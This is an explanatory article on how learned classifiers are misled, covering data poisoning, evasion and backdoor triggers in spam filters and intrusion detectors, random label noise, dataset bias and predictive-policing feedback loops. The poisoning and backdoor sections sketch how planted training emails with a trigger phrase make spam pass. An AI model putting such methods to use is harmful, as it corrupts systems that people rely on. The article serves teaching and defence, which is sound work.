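# Deliberately misleading a system that learns from data

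## How a classifier learns from examples and where it can be misled

Machine learning derives a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it by hand. To build a spam filter, for example, people mark old emails as spam or legitimate, and a program learns from them how to sort new ones. Intrusion detectors, malware scanners and image recognisers are built in much the same way. All of them can be misled by an adversary, which is anyone who chooses data to make a system err in a way they want. How easily an adversary can do this depends on how much of the data they control, what they know about the system, and how its operators train and guard it.

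An attacker can mislead a classifier by controlling very little of its training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say such attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because the adversary needs some control over the training process, but they also list several that have taken place. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

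### From examples to a rule

A classifier is a rule, learned from examples, that assigns an input to one of several classes, often with a probability. It uses only the input's features, which are its measured properties. An email's features might include whether the word "invoice" occurs, how many links the text has, and whether the sender is in the recipient's address book. A training example pairs the features of one input with a label, the class given to that example, such as "spam" or "legitimate".

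The label often comes from a different source than the input. For example, email users mark messages as junk, and paid annotators label pictures. Vassilev and colleagues describe malware classification in which attackers can submit files to a threat-sharing platform, but the labels come from antivirus signatures or another outside method. An attacker may therefore control some training inputs without controlling their labels.

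During training, a program uses labelled examples to search a set of candidate rules for a good one. During deployment, when the finished classifier is in use, it assigns a class to each new, unlabelled input.

What counts as "good" depends on the objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. The plainest objective for a classifier is a count of mistakes: a rule pays 1 for each training example on which its answer differs from the label, and 0 for each on which the two agree. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, writes the average payment as

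R̂(h) = (1/m) × Σᵢ 1{h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}

where h is a candidate rule, m is the number of training examples, xᵢ stands for the features of example i and yᵢ for its label. The term with the curly brackets equals 1 when rule and label disagree and 0 otherwise. This average is the empirical risk, and empirical risk minimisation means choosing the candidate for which it is lowest, in other words the rule with the fewest errors on the sample. Many systems use a smoother measure than a count, such as the squared difference between a predicted number and the label, but they minimise it over the training examples in the same way.

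That formula measures correctness only against the labels, so if yᵢ is wrong, it penalizes a rule that classifies the email correctly but not one that reproduces the mistake.

How well a classifier handles new inputs also depends on the set of candidate rules it chooses from. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) give the extreme case of a lookup table that stores the right answer for every training example. Its empirical risk is zero, but it is no help with new inputs. A narrower set of candidates, such as rules that add up a weight for each feature, generalizes better but may be too simple for the task. According to Barreno and colleagues, this choice also affects security, because the more closely a system fits its data, the more whoever supplies that data can steer it.

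### A filter that uses one word

Suppose a small firm has 200 correctly labelled emails, 100 legitimate and 100 spam. Its filter uses a single feature, whether the email contains the word "invoice".

| | Contains "invoice" | Does not contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Spam | 2 | 98 | 100 |

One yes-or-no feature allows only four rules. Calling every email legitimate makes 100 errors on the sample, and so does calling every email spam. Treating "invoice" as a sign of spam, and its absence as a sign of legitimate mail, makes 118 errors, on the 20 legitimate emails with the word and the 98 spam emails without it. The opposite rule makes 82 errors, on the 2 spam emails with the word and the 80 legitimate emails without it. Empirical risk minimisation picks this last rule, though it is wrong on 41% of the sample and would throw away every legitimate email without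 the word "invoice".

A probabilistic filter gets more out of the same counts. It estimates from the table that 20% of legitimate emails contain the word and 2% of spam emails do. It also needs prior odds, the odds that an email is spam before anyone looks at its words. Take these as equal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an email containing "invoice" is spam:

P(spam | "invoice") = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.01 / 0.11 ≈ 9%

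Counting directly from the table gives the same answer, since 2 of the 22 emails containing "invoice" are spam. Of the 178 emails without the word, 98 are spam, or about 55%. So the word is strong evidence that an email is legitimate, but its absence is only very weak evidence of spam.

The 9% depends on the prior odds as well as the word. If nine in ten arriving emails were spam, the same word counts would give 0.018 / 0.038, or about 47%. Practical filters also combine many words. The simplest treat words as independent within each class and multiply their effects. "Invoice" is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, so its presence divides the odds of spam by ten, whatever other words the email contains.

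The association depends entirely on the numbers 20 and 2, and the calculation uses no information about what an invoice is or why businesses send them.

### Why the training examples must resemble later cases

A mail filter's error count on a sample of past mail matters only as an estimate of its error rate on future mail. The estimate is good when the sample and the future mail come from the same source in the same proportions.

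Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Diochnos uses throughout, limits how far off the estimate is likely to be under that condition. Suppose the firm draws 200 emails independently from the same stream as its future mail, and fixes one rule before looking at them. The chance that the rule's error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate by ten percentage points or more is at most 2 × exp(−2 × 200 × 0.1²), or about 4%. The chance that any of the four one-word rules is off by that much is at most four times this bound, about 15%, and becomes negligible with 2,000 emails. Picking the rule with the fewest errors on a large sample is therefore sensible, because that rule is unlikely to be much worse than the best one available.

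Barreno and colleagues call the condition stationarity, meaning that future data have the same distribution as the training set. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of attacks on training data, that the success of machine learning has implicitly depended on stationarity. It can fail even when nobody intends to mislead the system. Random noise introduces errors into the examples, and dataset bias is a systematic difference between the examples and later cases.

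An adversary breaks the condition on purpose by planting emails that were not drawn from the stream of ordinary mail, so the inequality gives no protection against them. A larger sample reduces the part of the estimate's error that is due to chance, but if the adversary supplies 1% of the emails, the planted share is the same in a sample of 200,000 as in a sample of 200.

### Two points of attack

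An adversary can mislead the one-word filter in two ways. The first is to get emails into the training set that change the 20 or the 2. The second is to leave those counts alone and change the email being classified. A spammer who adds "invoice" to a message lowers its calculated probability of being spam from 55% to 9%, even though the filter's arithmetic is correct.

Data poisoning is adding, altering or removing training examples to change what a system learns. The poisoning budget is the number or share of examples that the adversary can control. Evasion is misleading a trained system by changing its input, without changing what it has learned. Vassilev and colleagues first sort attacks by whether they occur during training or deployment. Their taxonomy also covers attacks that do not manipulate data, such as tampering with a model's parameters or the learning program's source code, and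 attacks that extract private information without changing the classifications.

The division goes back at least to Barreno and colleagues, who developed it for a network intrusion detector, which labels traffic as normal or as an intrusion. They called an attack causative if it alters training by influencing the training data, and exploratory if it leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses by probing the detector or analysing it offline. Their exploratory class is slightly broader than evasion because it includes gathering information as well as using it.

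The two stages overlap in a system that keeps learning while in use. An email it classifies today may become a training example tomorrow. Barreno and colleagues observed that this flexibility helps the system adapt to change but may also make causative attacks simpler, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect. They also calculated how much effort such an attack would take against a detector simple enough to analyse exactly.

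That detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data, accepts whatever falls inside as normal, and flags the rest. It then retrains on everything it has accepted. The adversary wants it to accept a particular intrusion that now lies outside the sphere, so they submit points at the edge, on the side facing that intrusion. The detector accepts each point, and retraining moves the centre towards the intrusion. With n points already in the average, one more at the edge moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. These steps shrink as points are added, and the total distance moved grows only logarithmically with the number of points. Starting from N honest points, the adversary therefore needs at least N × (e^D − 1) planted ones to move the centre by D radii.

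For N = 100, an attacker needs at least 11 points to shift the boundary by a tenth of a radius, 172 for one radius, 639 for two and 1,909 for three. These figures assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, and that no new honest data arrives during the attack. Even under these conditions, a large shift takes many points. The concern is an intrusion just outside the boundary, which needs very few.

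The documented cases outside the laboratory fit this pattern. Vassilev and colleagues list Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down after less than 24 hours of interaction with users. They also list several campaigns at about the same time in which attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter, and an incident at VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, in which submissions of similar but not identical samples caused the service to misclassify a ransomware family. All of these systems updated themselves on what outsiders sent them, so the attackers didn't need to break in. This partly reconciles the incidents with NIST's view that poisoning is hard to mount, since it is much easier when the public supplies the data than when the operator chooses them.

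### Three aims

Adversaries also differ in the errors they want to cause, and some want the classifier to fail generally. Cinà and colleagues call a poisoning attack indiscriminate when the adversary manipulates a fraction of the training data to maximise classification error on ordinary, unaltered inputs. Making a system useless can also serve a further goal. Barreno and colleagues describe an intrusion detector that rejects so many legitimate web connections that its administrator switches it off. However, Vassilev and colleagues note that routine monitoring of accuracy usually reveals general failure.

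Other adversaries want to cause one chosen error and would prefer to leave everything else unchanged. A spammer may want a single message to get through. Others may want to block a message, as in the "focused" attacks demonstrated by Nelson and colleagues, which kept victims from receiving specific emails. A filter that loses one email out of thousands has almost the same accuracy as before, so checking overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such an attack.

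The adversary's remaining aim is to cause an error only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The adversary plants training examples that contain the trigger and carry a label the adversary has chosen, and the classifier learns a strong association between the two. This learned false response is called a backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the input at the time of use. For that reason they do not fit neatly into the 2006 scheme, in which an attack either alters training or leaves it alone.

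| Aim and route | What the adversary does to the training emails | What the adversary does to the later email | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General failure, by poisoning | Plants emails that shift the counts for many common words | Nothing | The filter misplaces so much mail that people stop using it |
| One chosen error, by poisoning | Plants emails that resemble one expected message | Nothing | That message goes to the wrong folder |
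| One chosen error, by evasion | Nothing | Rewrites the message, for instance by adding "invoice" | That message gets through |
| Error on a trigger, by a backdoor | Plants emails that contain a rare phrase and the label "legitimate" | Adds the phrase | Any spam with the phrase gets through |

The older computer security terms "integrity" and "availability" cover the same ground less clearly, because papers define them differently. Barreno and colleagues use "integrity attack" for one that gets an intrusion accepted as normal, and they class a campaign to block one person's legitimate mail as an attack on availability. Vassilev and colleagues count any forced prediction that serves the adversary's purpose as a violation of integrity, so the same campaign is an integrity attack under their definition.

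The difference between general failure and a chosen error is also one of degree. Barreno and colleagues place the targets on a continuous spectrum, from a single input to a very general class, such as any missed intrusion. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in between that poison the system's answers for a subpopulation of inputs that share certain features. For a spam filter, that could be all the mail from one company. Such an attack requires little knowledge of the model and few planted examples, though the number needed grows in proportion to the size of the subpopulation.

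## Random errors in the training data

People mislabel emails by accident. Someone clicks "junk" on a message they meant to archive, or a tired annotator picks the wrong class. These mistakes corrupt training data, as planted emails do, but each one usually does much less damage because nobody chooses which emails are mislabeled. With enough data, a program can often learn the right rule even when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

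*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the standard model of random errors in training data, called random classification noise. Every example starts with the correct label, which is then flipped with probability η, the noise rate, independently of the example's features and of flips to other labels. The features stay intact. The paper's illustration is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from a period of thorough searches. Occasionally a search misses a hidden stash or finds contraband that someone else put in an innocent traveller's bag.

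The noise rate must be below one half. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information, because each is as likely to be wrong as right. Above one half, they carry information again but point to the opposite of the right rule.

### Why the best rule stays best

Take a rule with true error R, meaning that it misclassifies a share R of emails. Scored against noisy labels, it shows a disagreement in two cases. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability R(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is flipped, which has probability (1 − R)η. If both are wrong they agree, since there are only two classes. The sum is

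observed error = R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + R(1 − 2η)

If each training label is flipped with probability η, where η is less than 1/2, a rule with true error e has an observed error of η + (1 − 2η)e on average. Both η and 1 − 2η are the same for every rule, and 1 − 2η is positive, so a rule with a higher true error also has a higher observed error. At η = 0.25, a perfect rule appears to be wrong 25% of the time, and true errors of 2% and 10% appear as 26% and 30%. The best rule still has the lowest observed error, and Diochnos points out that this holds even if none of the candidate rules is perfect.

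The formula also gives a way to estimate the noise. If one candidate is perfect, its expected disagreement rate is η, and no other candidate has a lower rate. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts by assuming that η is below 1/4, draws a sample, and checks whether any candidate disagrees with clearly less than 1/4 of the labels. If none does, the bound rises to 3/8, then 7/16, and so on, with a larger sample each time. The customs official therefore needs to know only that fewer than half the labels are wrong on average.

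This estimate fails when no candidate rule is perfect. The best one-word rule for the spam filter misclassifies 41% of emails, so if a quarter of the labels were flipped, its measured error would be 45.5%. Nobody could tell from that figure how much of the error came from the flipped labels rather than the rule.

### The price in data

Those are expected error rates, and the rates observed in a finite sample vary around them by chance. Noise makes this variation matter more because it narrows the gap between rules, from 8 points to 4 for the two rules above. Chance variation in an average falls only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many examples. In general, noise multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η and the data needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 4 at η = 0.25 and 25 at η = 0.4.

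Suppose the two rules never make a mistake on the same email, and the firm compares them on 200 emails. The worse rule scores higher in well under one sample in a thousand when the labels are clean, but in about 4% of samples when a quarter of the labels are flipped. Increasing the sample to 800 emails, with the same share of labels flipped, brings the risk back below one in a thousand.

Angluin and Laird turned this reasoning into a guarantee. It uses a tolerance ε, the true error that the chosen rule must stay below, and an acceptable chance δ that training fails to produce such a rule. If there are N candidates, one of them perfect, and the noise rate is at most η, then a sufficient number of examples, in Diochnos's version of the theorem, is

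m = 2 × ln(2N/δ) / (ε² × (1 − 2η)²)

The customs official in the 1988 paper wants to be right at least 80% of the time, and wants to be 98% sure of learning such a rule in one training period. So ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.02. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives these numbers:

| Noise rate η | Remaining share of the gap between rules | Multiple of data | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
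| Near 0 | 100% | 1 | 576 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 1.2 | 711 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 4 | 2,303 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 25 | 14,392 |
| 0.45 | 10% | 100 | 57,565 |

If the labels are known to be correct, 55 examples are enough, because the official can discard any rule that contradicts even one of them. With this method, a single wrong label may eliminate the right rule and leave no candidates.

The numbers of examples in the table are sufficient, but fewer are needed. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Fischer and colleagues, 1997) generalised an earlier result by Laird and showed that the number of examples need grow only with 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, rather than with 1/ε². The bound still includes the squared penalty for noise.

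Even with enough data, a computer may not be able to find the best rule in a reasonable time. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples is NP-complete, even for rules as simple as "spam if it contains all of these words". In the worst case, the running time of every known method explodes as the number of words grows. For this family of rules and some richer ones, they found a method that avoids the problem by testing each condition separately instead of searching for the best combination.

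A parity rule gives an answer that depends on whether the number of certain features present is odd or even. Such rules are easy to learn from clean labels, but no efficient method is known for learning them from labels with random noise. Diochnos reports that this problem is widely believed to be computationally hard, and several cryptographic schemes rely on that belief.

### The spam filter with a quarter of its labels flipped

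Now flip the labels of 25 emails in each class of the small firm's sample, chosen at random. On average the flips hit 5 of the 20 legitimate emails that contain "invoice" and half an email of the 2 spam ones. The expected counts become:

| Label after the flips | Contains "invoice" | Does not contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 15.5 | 84.5 | 100 |
| Spam | 6.5 | 93.5 | 100 |

Of the 22 emails containing "invoice", 6.5 on average are now labeled "spam", so the expected spam probability rises from 9% to about 30%. The formula for observed error gives the same answer, 0.25 + 0.09 × 0.5. The filter still classifies an email with "invoice" as legitimate, and the chance that random flips turn a majority of the 22 labels into "spam" is below 1%. On average, only 5.5 of the 50 wrong labels fall on emails that contain the word, whereas an adversary would target those emails.

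The errors distort the filter's probabilities more than its verdict. The word "invoice" now divides the odds of spam by only about 2.4 instead of ten, which matters when the filter combines the word with other evidence. If nine in ten arriving emails are spam, the noisy counts give an email with "invoice" a spam probability of 0.0585 / 0.074, or about 79%, instead of 47%, and the email goes to the junk folder. A firm that knows the noise rate can recover the original 9% by subtracting 0.25 from the 30% and dividing by 0.5, before it accounts for the share of spam in arriving email.

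### Neural networks trained on mostly wrong labels

The guarantee above covers a finite list of candidate rules. A neural network has enough adjustable weights to fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so it was not obvious that networks would tolerate noise in the same way.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how random label errors affect image classifiers. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and, for each one, added a number of images with labels drawn at random from all the classes. They then measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

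| Images | Random labels per clean label | Share of all labels that are correct | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 100 | 11% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes | 10 | 18% | Over 85% |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 5 | 17% | Over 70%, counting an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's top five |

These results are consistent with the limit of one half because that limit applies to two classes. With ten classes, the wrong labels are spread over nine alternatives, so the correct label can still be the most common one even when most labels are wrong. In the MNIST test, a digit had its correct label 11 times in 101 and each wrong label 10 times in 101.

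Rolnick and colleagues tested whether accuracy depended on the correct label's lead over the most common wrong label. They used 20 noisy labels per clean one and skewed the wrong labels towards particular classes. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one.

The researchers attribute this tolerance to averaging during training. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on the average of the corrections computed from a batch of images. Corrections from random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Consistent with this explanation, larger batches made the networks more tolerant of noise. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

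The networks also needed more data as the proportion of random labels rose. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 clean labels when each was accompanied by 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each was accompanied by 50. The whole training set therefore grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000, or 23-fold. In the two-class theory, adding α random labels per clean one makes 1 − 2η equal to 1/(1 + α), so the data needed should grow by (51/11)², or about 21-fold. The two figures are surprisingly close, given that the theorem doesn't cover ten classes or neural networks.

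The design was a less severe test than ordinary mislabelling, because adding noise never removed a clean label. When annotators make mistakes in a dataset of fixed size, each mistake also removes a correct example, and Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples did more harm than gaining wrong ones. Simpler models also performed much worse under the added noise. With 100 random labels per clean one, the accuracy of a perceptron, which only adds up weighted pixels, fell to 40% on MNIST.

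Later theory supports the main finding for evenly spread noise. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a network's error approaches the lowest achievable level as clean data accumulate, it also approaches that level with noisy labels, provided the noise probability is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The limit is one half for two classes and 90% for ten. In the MNIST test, about 89% of the labels were wrong, just under the ten-class limit. The proof covers only what happens as the dataset grows indefinitely, so it does not establish how well an actual network will do on an actual dataset. For other kinds of label noise, Priebe and colleagues only conjecture that methods which correct for the noise while still using the noisy data will do better than methods which ignore that data.

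### Where the tolerance ends

All these results assume that nobody chooses the errors. An adversary who can replace whole training examples can defeat any learning method by replacing a much smaller share of them, roughly equal to the error rate the method is trying to achieve. Even without an adversary, learning methods fail to tolerate random errors in several common situations.

A system that memorises its training data reproduces the random errors in it. An email filter might give each new email the label of the most similar old one, and be wrong 2% of the time with clean labels. If chance flips a quarter of the old labels, the filter gets 26% of new emails wrong (0.98 × 25% + 0.02 × 75%). A larger sample doesn't help, because the most similar email still has a one-in-four chance of carrying a wrong label. The filter has to average over many similar emails before the errors cancel. Networks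 can also memorise wrong labels, so the infinite-data result of Priebe and colleagues doesn't guarantee that a particular network has averaged them out.

Averaging also requires enough examples, and even a large dataset may contain very few of the kind that matters. Suppose a word occurs in only three training emails, all of them legitimate. At η = 0.25, the chance that at least two of the three labels flip, making the word look like a sign of spam, is about 16%. A filter with thousands of rare words will learn many false associations this way, even if its overall accuracy hardly changes.

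Random label errors cause a similar problem for rare classes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 emails are fraudulent, and 1% of the labels are flipped at random. About 99 fraudulent emails keep the label "fraud", and about 99 harmless ones are given it by mistake, so half of the emails labelled "fraud" are harmless. If 25% of the labels are flipped, that share rises to about 97%.

When a quarter of the labels are flipped, a perfect rule has a measured error rate of 25% and a rule that never flags anything has one of 25.5%, so the overall error rate gives little warning that a rule is useless. The firm needs to know how many frauds a rule catches and how many of its alarms are false. Diochnos describes guarantees for those two measures under random noise as recent work, and notes that they may need a lower bound on the noise rate as well as an upper one.

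The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that every email has the same chance of being mislabeled, because people make more mistakes on borderline cases. The Massart noise model instead gives each input x its own flip probability η(x), and requires all of these to stay below a bound that is less than one half. Every input is then still more likely to get its correct label than a wrong one, so a perfect rule still has the lowest expected disagreement with the noisy labels, but the ranking of imperfect rules can change.

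Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of sales pitches and 40% of newsletters. One rule misclassifies 4% of all mail, all of it sales pitches. Another misclassifies 10% of all mail, all of it newsletters. Each mistake on a sales pitch counts for 1 − 2 × 0.05, or 0.9, in the observed error, and each mistake on a newsletter for only 0.2. The first rule therefore appears 3.6 percentage points worse than a perfect one, and the second only 2 points worse. If the firm has no perfect rule to choose, it will pick the second, which makes two and a half times as many mistakes as the first.

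Massart noise also makes the computation harder. In 2019, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found a fast method, which Diochnos calls a major breakthrough, for learning rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The method only guarantees an observed error close to or below the bound on the noise rate. This guarantee is weak if a few inputs are very noisy and the rest are nearly clean. With a bound of 40%, for example, it allows an observed error of about 40% even if only 5% of all labels are wrong.

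If the flip probability exceeds one half for even one kind of input, a perfect rule may no longer match the labels best. Angluin and Laird give an example that can be adapted to email. All the mail is spam and comes in two kinds, which make up 10% and 90% of it. Annotators mislabel 60% of the first kind and 48% of the second. The correct rule, which calls everything spam, disagrees with the 49.2% of labels that are wrong. A rule that lets the first kind through disagrees with 47.2%, though it is wrong about a tenth of the mail. Collecting more emails makes the system more certain to choose the wrong rule, because most labels on the first kind will still be false.

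## Dataset bias that nobody intended

A training set can mislead a classifier even when every label is correct, because the examples may come from a different source than the cases the classifier will be used on. If the examples differ systematically from those cases, and nobody created the difference to mislead the classifier, it is called dataset bias. Collecting more data from the same source does not remove it.

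### A filter trained on another office's mail

Suppose the small firm keeps its 100 spam emails but borrows its 100 legitimate ones from an office where only 1 email in 100 mentions an invoice.

| | Contains "invoice" | Does not contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, from the office | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Spam | 2 | 98 | 100 |

With equal prior odds, the probability that an email containing "invoice" is spam is now 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01), or 67%, compared with 9% in the firm's own mail. The word has become evidence of spam even though nobody has mislabelled anything. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random raised the probability from 9% to only about 30%, so an email containing the word was still more likely to be legitimate.

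Counting errors leads to the same mistake. On the borrowed sample, the rule that marks emails containing "invoice" as spam and all others as legitimate makes 99 errors. The opposite rule makes 101, and calling all mail spam or all mail legitimate makes 100 either way. Empirical risk minimisation therefore picks the first rule, by a margin of one email, even though that rule is the worst of the four on the firm's own mail.

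If the office supplies 10,000 emails instead of 100, and the spam grows by the same factor, the expected counts become 100 and 200 and the probability is still 67%. The larger sample only reduces the influence of chance. With 100 emails of each class, chance makes the word look neutral or innocent in about four samples out of ten. With 1,000 of each, this happens in about one sample in 25, and with 10,000 practically never, so the extra data make the filter more likely to treat the word as a sign of spam. Testing the filter on more of the office's mail wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test emails have the same gap.

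Including a little of the firm's own mail would help much more. If just over 5% of the legitimate emails came from the firm, the spam probability for "invoice" would fall below 50%, and if half of them did, it would fall to 16%. A firm that already knows how often its correspondents mention invoices could also replace the 1% with 20% in the calculation, but it would have to know that this word needs correcting.

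### Where the gap comes from

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) divides the causes of harm in machine learning into six kinds, several of which lie in the data. Data have selection bias if the distribution of the training data differs from the true one. Examples are the borrowed office mail and a dataset collected through a smartphone app, which reaches fewer older and poorer people.

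A group can also have too few examples in the data without any selection bias. A group that makes up 5% of the population makes up about 5% of a fair sample, so a small sample contains too few of its members to learn from. Suresh and Guttag count this as representation bias too. Collecting more data the same way does help here, because it adds examples from the group even though the group's share stays the same.

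Measurement bias arises when the recorded feature or label stands in for the thing the designer wants to know. Police data record arrests rather than crimes, and medical data record diagnoses rather than illnesses. The error becomes a bias when its size differs between groups. If a factory watches some workers more closely, it will record more mistakes by those workers, even if all are equally careful.

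Suresh and Guttag contrast this with measurement that only adds random noise, in which case they say enough data will lead to the right model. That claim is too strong, because random label flips distort the spam filter's probabilities no matter how large the sample is.

Labels can also record past prejudice. Suresh and Guttag describe two engineers whose systems do worse for women. One builds a smile detector from a dataset with few pictures of women, and she fixes the problem by collecting more of them. Her colleague predicts which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. He also collects more examples of women, but his model does not change, because the new ratings come from the same source as the old ones. He would need a better measure of whether a candidate can do the job.

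Suresh and Guttag use the term historical bias for data that accurately describe a world that is itself flawed. In 2018, 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women. An image search for "CEO" that showed 5% women would match that figure, but people could still reasonably object to it. This differs from the spam filter's dataset bias because there may be no gap between the data and the cases. The dispute is about what the search ought to show, which no sampling method can settle.

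### Image collections that are not interchangeable

The effect of dataset bias can be measured well in image recognition, because many research groups have built collections of images of the same everyday objects. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained classifiers on each of six image collections to find pictures containing cars. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is higher when the classifier ranks pictures with cars above those without. The average score was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones.

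They also trained a program to tell which of 12 collections an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some differences were easy to see. One collection showed cars mostly from the side, and another had many racing cars. Others came from photographers' habits, such as taking pictures of mugs with the handle on the right.

The borrowed office mail most resembles a cause that Torralba and Efros call negative set bias. A car detector learns from pictures of cars and from a sample of everything else, and the second sample may be unrepresentative. When Torralba and Efros tested car and person detectors against "everything else" from all six collections, scores fell by 15% to 22% for three of the collections. The firm's "everything else" is legitimate mail, and the office provided a poor sample of it.

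Unlike the extra office mail, pictures from another collection still had some value. For detecting cars in the PASCAL collection, one example from the LabelMe collection was worth about 0.26 of a PASCAL example. Torralba and Efros estimated that a modest improvement on the results from PASCAL's 1,250 examples would take about ten times as many PASCAL examples, or roughly 50,000 from LabelMe.

Making collections much larger has not removed the differences between them. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million images from each of three large internet collections. It identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. As a check, they divided a single collection at random into fake "datasets", and the network could do little except memorise individual images. The experiment shows that the collections differ, but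 it doesn't measure how much harm the differences do when someone uses the data for another task. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers now use the same test well beyond photographs, including on 15 public collections of brain scans.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

A system can also bias the data it later learns from. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from internet searches, and from 2011 to 2014 its estimates were consistently too high. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) reports the common explanation that Google had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who did not have flu. The paper contrasts this with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted on purpose.

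Predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The company PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, so that each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in the same area. The model suits earthquakes better than crimes. Seismographs are everywhere, as a critic quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out, so they detect earthquakes wherever they happen, but police find more crime where they patrol.

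Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then simulated a 20% increase in recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the new records back in. Predicted crime in those places rose further and further above predicted crime elsewhere.

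The 20% was an assumption, and so was the map's premise that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum explains in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the human rights research group HRDAG. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, noted that the study did not examine predictions from a working police deployment. Location data alone is enough to bias the predictions, so PredPol did not answer such criticism by saying that its algorithm uses no data on race.

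*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed mathematically how the loop works. Its simplest model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each area, in proportion to the crime recorded there so far. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of that colour. The chance of finding a crime equals the area's true crime rate, so the officer is neither prejudiced nor careless.

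If the two rates are equal, the share of patrols sent to each area eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one area ends up with more than 80% of the patrols.

If the rates differ, the officer ends up patrolling only one area. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn and crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from B is

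λ_B × n_B / (λ_A × n_A + λ_B × n_B)

If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B and the officer visits both equally, 52.4% of the new records come from B, which is the correct share. But that share of the records then gives B 52.4% of the patrols, so 54.8% of the next records come from there. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share is certain to approach 100%.

The theorem does not give a speed, and with such similar rates convergence is very slow. On average, B's count grows as A's count raised to the power 1.1. Starting from 100 records each, it would take about 3.5 trillion records for B to reach 90% of the total. The loop runs much faster when the rates differ more or when records are discarded sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, for which the correct split was 56.7% to 43.3%, and removed 1% of the balls at random each day.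 Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn model moved towards sending every patrol to the first area.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because reports keep coming in from areas without patrols. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and both follow the true rates, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives B a final share of 53.6% in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, only slightly above the correct 52.4%. The first of the two Oakland areas gets 59.9% instead of 56.7%.

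### Correcting the loop

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often patrols visit the area. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the system ignores 90% of the crimes officers find there and 10% of those they find in B. With rates of 10% and 11%, 1,000 patrols find about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. After the discards, 9 and 9.9 remain, which is the correct ratio of 10 to 11.

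The method changes only the records that go into the prediction program. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol in simulations lasting a year, the predictions still fluctuated, but around the correct split. The guarantee depends on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go, and on residents' reports following the true rates too. There is evidence that residents' reports don't. In a simulation based on Bogotá, Akpinar and colleagues found that a system trained only on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where people reported less crime.

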